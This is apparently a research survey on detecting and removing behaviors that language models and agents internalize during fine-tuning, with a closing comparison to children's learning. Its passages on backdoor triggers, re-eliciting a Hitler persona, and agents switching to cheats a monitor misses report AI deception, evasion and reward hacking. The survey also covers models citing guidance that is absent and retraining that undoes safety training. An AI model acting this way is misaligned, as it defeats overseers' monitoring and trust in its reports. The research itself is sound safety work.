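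To learn how a model produces a behavior, researchers have to examine its internal calculations. Bai and colleagues did this for the two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers after training gradually removed its written steps. In 1234 × 5678, for example, the hundreds digit of the answer depends on 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6. These products add up to 61, and the 5 carried from the tens place makes 66, so the network has to write 6 and carry 6.

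In the first layer, each attention head attended to one pair of digits at a time, one from each number, and the network stored information about the pair at that position in the text. Just before the network wrote the hundreds digit, heads in the second layer attended to the positions that stored the pairs that digit depends on. The written steps had become a pattern of storing and retrieving partial products.

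Bai and colleagues ran two further tests to compare this network with one that had trained only on problems and answers and had failed to learn. They changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the successful network, the middle digits responded to all the input digits they should depend on, while in the failed network some of these effects were missing. They also fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered running totals such as the 66 much more accurately from the successful network.

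Changing an input digit shows that the answer depends on that digit, but not where in the network the dependence lies. The probe finds a place where the running total is present, but the network might not use it there. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), for example, editing a network's weights made the network about 10,000 times less likely to reproduce memorized text, yet a probe for traces of that text scored exactly as before. To locate the cause in the multiplication network, one could overwrite the internal 66 with 67 and see whether the network then writes 7. Bai and colleagues did not report such a test.

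The other successful network, which was trained without written steps but with the extra task of keeping a running sum, reached 99% accuracy. It formed a similar pattern of stored pairs, but one of its heads also attended to all the necessary digits at once. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can work somewhat differently inside, so a circuit found in one still has to be tested for in the other.

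### Directions in the weight change

This kind of analysis starts from a known procedure, and a reviewer may not know what to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the change in the weights themselves. They subtract the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and break the difference into directions, ordered by size:

W_after − W_before = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

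Each uᵢ is a direction in which training changed a layer's output, and σᵢ is the size of that change. The method monitors the 20 directions with the largest σᵢ in each of two weight matrices per layer. It records how closely the model's internal activity aligns with each direction on ordinary requests, and flags any request whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

Zhong and Raghunathan first tested this on models with *backdoors*, which make them comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appears. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to requests with the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in ordinary requests.

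That exception matters for internalized routines. A backdoor stands out because its trigger is rare, but a coding agent that has learned to run tests does so in most sessions, so that activity would help define the normal range. Reading the transcripts that line up most strongly with each direction is more suitable for such behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for three public models and found that 26 of Qwen's directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in each of the others. Qwen then used emoji in 50% of responses to prompts where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two models.

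This audit can reveal only behavior that occurs in the transcripts, and it needs the original weights, which outsiders often lack. It can also miss subjects that were in the training data. In samples of OLMo's training data, about 2% to 4% of examples were political, yet none of the directions had a political label. The audit alone cannot show whether those examples changed the model's behavior very little or whether it failed to detect a change.

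Directions that help detect a behavior don't necessarily control it. Zhong and Raghunathan also studied models that developers had trained to forget certain subjects. The method flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget him, but removing the flagged directions from the model's activity did little to undo the forgetting. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, the method flagged only 36% of relevant responses, but intervening on such directions restored 77% of the original performance on a biology test. The effects of intervening are better evidence of where training changed the model than the flags are.

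### Inspecting the data instead

A developer who has the training data can look for a behavior before it enters the model's weights. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues did this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), using pairs of responses with one marked as preferred. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each tending to respond to a particular topic or style. If a feature is more active in the preferred responses than in the others, training will probably strengthen the behavior it represents.

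Across the dataset, these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed after training. They explained 58% for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1% of the data. The analysis also predicted that training would weaken the model's refusals of unsafe requests, and a separate safety test confirmed this. The percentages are a less independent check than the safety test, because the researchers made and checked the predictions with the same kind of features, on prompts from the same dataset.

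A correlation of this kind does not show which part of the data causes a behavior, so Bhalla and colleagues also planted a behavior in the data themselves. They rewrote 5% of the examples to mention goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on one set of tests. When they counteracted this signal during training, the mentions fell substantially. The experiment shows that the rewritten examples caused the behavior, but not which weights are responsible for it.

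A developer could apply the same approach to agents by comparing trajectories recorded with and without a harness, listing the routines that differ, and testing for each one after training. The list would cover only routines that appear in the records, but a reviewer could use it to decide what to look for.

### What different forms of internalization hide

Internalized behavior is easiest to detect when it consists of visible actions. Ye and colleagues could still count how often their model reloaded a saved workbook, although it no longer had a rule to do so. Behavior in rare situations is the hardest to detect. A reviewer can read a harness rule for an emergency without waiting for one. Without that rule, if the emergency arises in one task out of 1,000, she would have to watch about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even once what the model does.

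When a model recalls a rule in its written reasoning, a reviewer has more to read but cannot assume the recollection is accurate. In the worst case in Liu and colleagues' results table, nearly half of the trajectories cited guidance that was not there. Across the table, 54% to 88% of trajectories gave no textual sign of the skill file without cleaning, compared with 90% to 99% with cleaning. The actions themselves remained just as visible, so these figures measure only what a reader can learn about a behavior's origin.

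Internalization is hardest to detect when a model no longer writes out its steps. Deng and colleagues' model went from writing roughly 246 tokens of steps to writing none, so a reader could check only the answer. Bai and colleagues recovered part of a similar calculation because their network had only two layers and they knew from arithmetic which totals to look for. A reviewer has no comparable formula for finding the unwritten reasoning behind an agent's judgment that its code is finished.

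## Preventing or removing internalized behavior

An accountant might want Harness-Zero's spreadsheet agent to stop writing computed values instead of formulas but keep its other skills. A developer can try to prevent the habit during training or remove it afterwards. Both are harder than deleting a line from a skill file, because one training run usually teaches many things at once.

### Why the training prompt matters

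Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token i a score z_i, called a *logit*. It turns these scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j).

Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token in the training answer. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. Suppose a training answer begins with a Spanish word. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model may already give that word a probability of 0.9, so the gradient has size 0.1. Without that request, the probability might be 0.2 and the gradient would have size 0.8, eight times as large.

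Real training is more complicated because an answer has many tokens that all depend on the same weights, and because the optimizer matters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) points out that Adam, a common optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the updates would hardly change. The size of a push also doesn't determine whether the model will later show what it learned with the prompt, without it, or both.

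### Asking for the unwanted trait

In *inoculation prompting*, developers train a model on examples that include a prompt asking for an unwanted trait, then remove the prompt after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the trained model then shows the trait much less by default. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to school mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how often each model showed only one of these two traits. The first figure is for the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and the second is for the same prompt with "Be concise" added.

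| Prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1%, 2% | 3%, 0% |
| Asks for Spanish | 35%, 75% | 4%, 0% |
| Asks for capitals | 0%, 0% | 100%, 96% |

The model trained with a neutral prompt learned both traits, so it rarely showed just one. Asking for capitals during training almost completely prevented a model from using them afterwards. Asking for Spanish worked less reliably, since adding two words to the test prompt changed the result by 40 points.

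Tan and colleagues think the prompt works by making the examples less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. To test this, they first taught a model that a character called Alice answers in German and one called Bob answers in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice", and Bob still answered in Spanish. When they skipped the first step, Bob switched to German. The prompt therefore worked only when the model already associated it with the trait. But in a similar test with capital letters, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

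An inoculated model can still show the trait when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name in a certain format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training cut this to almost zero in nine of ten runs. When the researchers put that prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona out. With a second inoculation prompt, only very similar wording revived the trait.

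*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a trait more strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculation. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording, so measuring it could help a reviewer choose which prompts to test.

Training a model on its own answers can weaken these triggers. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the original inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own text and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. In a related test, training on its own text did not help Qwen3-32B.

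### Replacing the prompt with an adapter

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a small added set of weights, called an adapter, instead of an English prompt, because users can type a prompt but not weights. They first train this adapter to produce the unwanted trait. They then freeze it and attach it while a second adapter trains on data containing both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

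The adapter method can work for abilities that no prompt can elicit. In one test, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher the model did not know. Models trained with the adapter learned French without reliably learning the cipher, while inoculation prompting failed to prevent models from learning the cipher. In three other tests, the researchers found no new triggers created by the basic adapter method. Across nine tests, however, it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting, and the results were too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are overall.

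*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) later found a more serious loss. It trained models on answers that combined reckless advice about extreme sports with some historical background, which the models were meant to keep providing. The adapter weakened the trigger on two of three models but also eliminated the historical background.

Africa and Holmes's own method uses an invented token as the training prompt and deletes it before release. A Qwen model trained this way gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when a user typed the English prompt, compared with 32% after inoculation with an English prompt and added clean examples. The method failed on flattery and harassment, and Africa and Holmes conclude that even where it succeeds, it hides the behavior instead of removing it. They also note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude models, so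 this distinction already matters in practice.

### Leaving the skill file in the training input

If a prompt reduces how much training changes the weights, a developer might hope to prevent a model from internalizing a skill by leaving the skill file in the training examples. Liu and colleagues tested this by training some of their Qwen models with the file in the input and comparing them with the models trained after its removal. The table shows the percentage of test tasks each model solved without the file.

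| Task, model and weights trained | Untrained | File kept | File dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B, all | 39.4 | 76.3 | 83.9 |
| ALFWorld, 4B, adapter only | 39.4 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| ALFWorld, 9B, all | 48.2 | 74.8 | 82.8 |
| WebShop, 4B, all | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| ARC puzzles, 4B, all | 2.0 | 5.3 | 13.3 |

Leaving a support in the training input therefore does not prevent the model from internalizing the skill. The 4B model trained with the file solved more ALFWorld tasks without it than the untrained model solved with it (67.5%). The retained share is 1.31, compared with 1.58 when the file was dropped.

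Part of this gain came from practice. With 773 training examples, the 4B model trained with the file in its input reached 71.5%, compared with 54.7% for the control that had never been given the file. After subtracting the gain from practice, the retained share is 0.60, compared with 0.99 when the file was dropped. Keeping the file prevented some of the learning, especially when training changed only an adapter.

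The selection of examples may explain why the file did not work like an inoculation prompt. If a model trains on an unselected sample of its own text under the same prompt, the updates to its weights cancel out on average. Liu and colleagues kept only successful attempts, so training favored whatever had led to success, with or without the file. The rooms and objects in a household task also look the same whether or not the file is present, so the model may have learned to respond to them directly. Tan and colleagues found a similar result in models trained on insecure code with a prompt asking for a malicious assistant. The models rarely gave malicious answers afterwards, but they still wrote insecure code.

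### Restoring a checkpoint or subtracting a change

Restoring an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, is the surest way to remove what later training added. The developer can compare the two sets of weights number by number, then test whether the older model lacks the habit. But for the 4B model trained without the file, restoring the earlier checkpoint would cut success from 83.9% to 39.4% on ALFWorld and from 39.2% to 6.8% on WebShop. The developer would have to retrain the model on corrected data to recover those gains.

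Subtraction tries to remove only one behavior. A developer trains a copy of the original model on the unwanted behavior alone and records the change in its weights, τ. The edited model is then

W_edited = W − λτ,

where λ sets the strength of the edit. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a large λ can damage general abilities. In tests on image models, *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) reports that λ = 0.5 lowered accuracy on the target task by 23.0 points and on two control tasks by 1.0 and 1.7. With λ = 1, the losses were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Beyond that, all three fell together, so a stronger edit only made the model worse.

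Language models can lose more of their other abilities. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) compared several ways to subtract traits such as a tendency to invent facts. One method suppressed traits well, but in the worst case the model then solved only 0.30% of grade-school mathematics problems.

A low score on the target task is therefore not enough to show that subtraction worked. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested subtraction on robot-control models. Success on the other tasks averaged 73.9% after subtraction, compared with 95.6% after full retraining. Two quick measures, including the similarity between the tasks' weight changes, did not predict which other tasks the models would get worse at, so a developer would have to test them all. The edited models also relearned the removed skill much faster than models that had never had it, which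 suggests that subtraction had blocked the skill without erasing it.

### Training the behavior away

A developer could instead train the spreadsheet agent on examples that use formulas. This doesn't require an old checkpoint, but fine-tuning can damage unrelated abilities. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning Mistral 7B on Shakespearean dialogue lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 59.8% to 47.9%. The same training did not lower a DeepSeek model's score.

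The old behavior may also survive in situations that the new examples don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations, and the malicious answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, they appeared 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as under ordinary prompts. That is still rare, but GPT-4o gave no malicious answers before it was trained on insecure code.

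Further training can reverse a behavior while leaving in place the weight change that produced it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to make their answers shorter, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. SOLAR's average answer fell from 126.5 tokens to 72.1 after the edit and rose to 128.2 after fine-tuning. Qwen3-14B's answers also returned most of the way to their original length, while the other three models' answers stayed short. Across all the experiments, which also covered a second behavior, fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of what the edits had removed from the weights.

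Tests of whether a behavior has been removed should include different kinds of questions and a little retraining. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried existing methods for making models forget facts and programming skills. Some models refused direct questions but still answered correctly when given candidate answers or a yes-or-no question. Gradual edits to a single layer removed skill in the programming language Perl, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost performance. People with full access to a model's weights can also undo its safety training.

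### Confining a behavior in advance

Lin and colleagues try to make later removal easier by limiting where fine-tuning can leave its changes. They write the model's weights as

W = W_base + M ⊙ (W_tuned − W_base),

where M is a grid of zeros and ones and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A zero leaves the original weight in place. Training adjusts both M and the weight changes, using as few ones as it can while keeping the loss on the task below a set limit.

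Setting all of M to zero restores the original model exactly, but it also removes everything else the model learned from this fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues therefore also train an *eraser*, a sequence of 20 artificial tokens placed before the user's text. It pushes the model's internal activity back toward the original's without changing any weights.

In their simplest task, four models learned to answer every request with "I don't know". After the researchers confined the change, the models still gave this answer at least 97.5% of the time, and adding the eraser reduced that to at most 1%. However, even with the eraser, the models' token probabilities differed from those of the original models, with an average KL divergence of 0.40 to 1.44 per token. For the DeepSeek model, confinement helped keep the divergence to 1.04, compared with 4.15 when the researchers trained an eraser in the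 same way for an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Shakespearean style was harder to confine. In the table, another model rates the style from 0 to 5.

| Version | Mistral: style | Mistral: MMLU | DeepSeek: style | DeepSeek: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 59.8% | 0.01 | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 1.75 | 47.9% | 1.73 | 54.5% |
| Confined | 1.18 | 55.4% | 0.98 | 55.4% |
| Confined, with eraser | 0.07 | 42.3% | 0.005 | 37.4% |

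Confining the change lowered the style score by a third or more, but avoided much of the damage to Mistral's general knowledge. The eraser removed the style but lowered MMLU scores by 13 points for Mistral and 18 for DeepSeek. The set of changed weights was also not very small. Across the four models, M switched off only 30% to 55% of the change for style, compared with 38% to 78% for the fixed answer.

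Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, separates wanted from unwanted behavior during training. It adds two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training updates only the adapter to be deleted. Otherwise, training updates both.

The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. When they penalized detected cheating, the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the full model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of attempts, but cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero after the researchers deleted the second adapter. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Separating the adapters' updates mattered, because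 when the researchers updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

GRAFT can also train a model on existing trajectories. Ward and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-32B on coding trajectories that included cheating. The trained model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered trajectories. In Africa and Holmes's tests, however, GRAFT kept less of the wanted trait than their own method did on Qwen and Gemma models. GRAFT also needs a monitor that can recognize at least some of the unwanted behavior during training. The spreadsheet tests rewarded computed values, so nobody would have had a reason to make a monitor flag them until an accountant complained.

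## Where the comparison between children and models fails

A developer can delete an adapter or go back to an older copy of the weights, but a parent has no equivalent way to undo a child's habit. Researchers who train models still often describe their work in terms of human learning. Lu and colleagues, who withdrew skill files from a model in stages, write that people first follow explicit instructions and later carry out the same behavior from memory. Tsilivis and colleagues also apply their example of a learner driver to errors. They write that people who do something automatically can make more mistakes when conditions change, and they found that networks that had learned to count silently did worse on unfamiliar lists. They offer no data on drivers.

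In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) draw on Vygotsky's theory to propose agents that set their own goals, learn from what people say to them, and then produce similar language to guide themselves. One existing program, IMAGINE, recombines descriptions of what it has done into new goals. An agent that has heard "you grasped the red cup" and "you moved the blue chair" might decide to move the red cup. Colas and colleagues concede that few programs generate their own guidance, and that exposure to human culture may not be enough to produce an autonomous social learner.

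Later projects took up parts of this program. *The SocialAI School* (2023) offers tools for studying social skills in artificial agents. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, built an agent that imitates people by way of an inner description m of what it is doing:

p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, m) p(m | s) dm,

where s is the situation and a the action. Two players facing the same kitchen in a cooking game may act differently because one is thinking "fetch onions" and the other "clear the plates". During training, a separate model that can interpret images describes recordings of human play. Afterwards the agent generates its own descriptions at regular intervals. It imitated people more closely and with more variety than earlier methods did. That makes the design useful, but Trivedi and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it works as a brain does.

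According to Arievitch and van der Veer, psychologists intended the word "internalization" to apply only to people, not to animals. The value of extending it to models depends on whether what holds for children also holds for models.

### What the learner does with help

*Co-constructionism and development* (Valsiner, 1996) contrasts two accounts of how culture passes between people. In the first, the learner either accepts a fixed message or makes an error. Valsiner thinks this account suits technical systems, where accurate copying is the goal. In the second, the learner takes the message apart and reassembles it in a new form. Context distillation fits the first account, because its training loss reaches zero only when the student model's probabilities match the teacher's. The loss therefore penalizes a student model that reaches the right answer in its own way, whereas a scout who turns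 a customer's shortcut into her own method has learned something.

Reinforcement learning narrows this difference by rewarding any route to success, and on-policy distillation at least starts from the model's own attempts. But the developer still chooses the tasks and the reward. A child can also refuse a task, and *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* treats some resistance to parents as a normal part of growing autonomy. A model that declined a household task in SKILL0 would have failed it.

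The difference between children and models may be smaller inside the network than the training objective suggests. Tsilivis and colleagues' single-layer networks could not carry out a long series of steps in order, so the ones that learned to count without writing out the steps must have replaced the written procedure with another. Vygotsky's claim that an operation changes structure as it becomes internal may therefore fit these networks better than it fits users of the mental abacus, who keep the columns and hand movements.

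Children also interpret help as a judgment of themselves. Sierksma and Brummelman ran three experiments with 619 children aged seven to nine for *Here, Let Me Do It for You* (2025). In the first, the children solved six puzzles on a laptop and were told that they had got three right, whatever their real score. They then learned that a researcher had decided they needed the correct answer, a hint or no help. Across the experiments, children who received help felt less competent and liked the task less than children who received none. The effects were modest, and hints discouraged children about as much as answers did.

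Support can thus fail because of what a child thinks it means. The agent experiments show no sign of this. When a model trained with all its skill files did badly without them, Lu and colleagues attributed this to overreliance on the files and the mismatch between training and test conditions. Advice about protecting a learner's confidence therefore has no obvious use in designing a harness.

### Judging when to withdraw help

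Colas and colleagues describe caretakers who adapt their help to a child's aims and abilities. Most schedules for withdrawing help from models take much less into account. Deng and colleagues deleted written steps at a fixed rate, and SKILL0 dropped skill files according to success rates. A tutor who sees a girl turn the wrong block can ask her why, and may find that she has mistaken a hole for a half-hole, which a success rate cannot reveal.

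Tutors who respond to understanding do differ from schedules, but nobody knows how much a model loses by learning from a schedule instead. Wood's contingent rule also depended only on whether the child's last step had succeeded, and in the large replication it did no better than cruder teaching. That experiment did not test a tutor who diagnosed misunderstandings. Harness-Zero's reviewer came closer to such a tutor because it read each response before correcting it, but Ye and colleagues did not compare it with a reviewer that stepped in on a schedule.

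### Following a rule and adopting its purpose

A child may learn to follow a rule without adopting its purpose, which Wertsch calls mastery without appropriation. The agent studies measured only behavior, so they cannot show whether a model has adopted the purpose of a routine. Child psychologists also have to infer this from behavior, but they observe more of it.

*Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a removal test in which children were tempted to cheat. An experimenter asked children aged four and a half to guess which toy animals lay under some scarves, without peeking and using only one fingertip to touch. She then left each child alone for three minutes with the game, which nobody could win without cheating. Harness-Zero's model had no comparable incentive to skip reloading a workbook. A closer parallel would be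 an agent that could finish sooner or score higher by not checking.

Obedience may still come from a wish to avoid punishment. *The emergence of human prosociality* suggests that enforcing a rule on others with nothing to gain is a better sign of commitment to it. Children do this from about age three, according to *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*. The questionnaire in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* also asks mothers whether a child gets upset when a guest breaks a household rule, admits wrongdoing, and tries to make amends.

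Developers could borrow these measures. They could give a spreadsheet agent a workbook that another agent had damaged and see whether it pointed out the damage, or interrupt its check and see whether it reported the interruption. Success would show that the routine extends beyond the trained situation, unless the developer had trained the agent to make such reports.

Even this wider evidence leaves a child's motive uncertain. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, which discusses a Chinese text on children's duties, distinguishes a child who obeys to avoid shame from one who understands why the rule matters. The two may behave alike for years. Adults can at least draw on their own memories of shame and understanding to interpret a child, but not to interpret a model.

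### Years of company and thousands of runs

SKILL0's training on household tasks ran for at most 180 steps, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of up to 23,040 attempts. During the first two thirds of training, the model could use some of the same six files. A child hears "check your work" far less often, but from different people, in different words and about different subjects. More practice with less variety may be one reason why Liu and colleagues' models learned to cite the skill file itself along with its advice. Researchers could test this by rewording the file at every attempt.

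A child also grows while she learns. Tsilivis and colleagues require a network to keep the same design throughout internalization, by analogy with a single brain that reorganizes itself. The analogy suits an adult learning to drive better than a seven-year-old learning arithmetic, whose memory will improve over the next few years whether or not anyone teaches her. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, smaller networks could not absorb a search procedure that larger networks absorbed at least in part. A child who still needs help may manage without it later because her capacity has increased. The capacity of a fixed-size model does not grow in this way, so Vygotsky's prediction that a child will do alone tomorrow what she does with help today does not carry over to it.

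Outside help and self-control may also work together better in a child than in a model. Valsiner argues that a child and the people around her both control each of her psychological functions, so one can take over when the other fails. For example, a parent can remind a tired child who forgets to remind herself. This claim is theoretical, and outside help can also hinder people. Worked examples, for instance, can hinder students who already know the material. Still, Wang and colleagues found that restoring prompts did harm, which is a reason not to expect such a backup in models.

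### Experiments that only models allow

Some differences make models easier to study than children. Developers can restore an earlier checkpoint, and they can train identical copies of a model with and without a support, whereas no two children are identical. Tsilivis and colleagues used 30 random starting points, so they could tell a dependable effect from a lucky run. Wang and colleagues could not do this because they used single runs.

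Thirty copies of one network are also a less varied sample than 30 children. Training them from different random starting points shows how reliably a training method works on that network. The 285 children in the scaffolding replication differed in language, attention and temperament, so a result that held across them would apply more widely. To learn as much about models, researchers have to vary the model too.

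Researchers can also record all of a network's internal activity and alter it during a task. Bai and colleagues used such recordings to find stored partial products in a network that multiplied without writing out intermediate steps. Leont'ev had no such record for the woman who never touched her cards, so he could only ask her what she had been doing with them.

### Private speech and chain of thought

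Children talk themselves through a hard task, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likens this written reasoning to the inner monologue that people report. Self-talk and written reasoning can both break a problem into parts, and learners can stop saying or writing out the steps as they improve.

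External supports disappear in different ways in children and in models. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) explains that the behaviorist John Watson thought self-directed speech became quieter until it was silent. Vygotsky thought its grammar and meaning changed, so that a single word such as "interview" could stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare. Fernyhough has proposed that inner speech is normally condensed but expands into something like full dialogue under stress or difficulty.

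When developers train a model by deleting its written steps one by one, it gets no training in bringing them back for a hard problem. The networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on a mixture of lengths could still write the steps, but a token in the input set how much they wrote, whereas a person can notice that a problem is hard and slow down. People can also still talk to themselves aloud as adults. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), adults playing a video game spoke to themselves at about eight words a minute, half the children's rate.

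Private speech and chain of thought also have different origins. A child's private speech grows out of conversations in which words already had a use. A model learns from text, and often from rewards for correct answers. *LLMs and the ZPD* (2026) argues that the way models use words resembles what Vygotsky called primitive thinking, because they use words to bring about effects but have not yet learned to use them as representations. If so, a model's chain of thought may serve a different function from a child's private speech, even when the two read alike.

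Similar or different wording is weak evidence of whether a model's talk serves the same function as a child's. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, told GPT-4o that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks. They sorted its 509 utterances into ten categories, such as plans, questions and commands to oneself, and compared the proportions with those in two studies of children. The correlation was 0.01 with the first study and 0.93 with the second. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the tasks, since the children in the first study had a set goal and adult help, while those in the second played freely. However, GPT-4o had no blocks, so its talk could not guide any building. The experiment therefore shows that a model can imitate how small children talk, but not what function the talk serves.

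People's reports about their own minds can be wrong. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that questionnaires on inner speech sometimes agree poorly with one another. The questionnaires also seem to conflict with studies in which people note what is in their minds whenever a beeper sounds. In Sierksma and Brummelman's experiments, children given the answer were more likely than children given a hint to misreport what help they had received.

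Models' written reasoning can mislead in similar ways. Liu and colleagues' models cited a missing skill file, and the model trained with OPHSD cited past cases it could not look up. But an agent that wrongly credits a skill file may still be acting on the rest of what it wrote.

To find out whether words drive behavior, researchers have to interfere with them. Psychologists have people repeat the days of the week during a task, which blocks inner speech, and compare this with tapping a pattern, which is also distracting but leaves speech free. A researcher can replace a single sentence in a model's written reasoning, but cannot swap one thought for another in a child. If "the lamp is probably on the desk" becomes "the lamp is probably on the shelf" and the agent still goes to the desk, that sentence did not determine where it went.

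### What carries over

Some inferences from children to models still hold because they do not depend on how the learner works. Good performance with a support does not show that the learner can perform as well without it. The same behavior can have different causes, and a learner who has stopped showing the steps may still be carrying out some version of them.

Other inferences are only hypotheses until someone tests them on models. Examples are that gradual withdrawal works better than sudden withdrawal, that understanding a rule's purpose makes conduct more coherent, and that a learner who has stopped writing out the steps can start again when a problem is hard. Some of these are uncertain even for children. Experiments have not clearly shown that gradual withdrawal benefits children, so the comparison with children is weak grounds for withdrawing a model's harness gradually.
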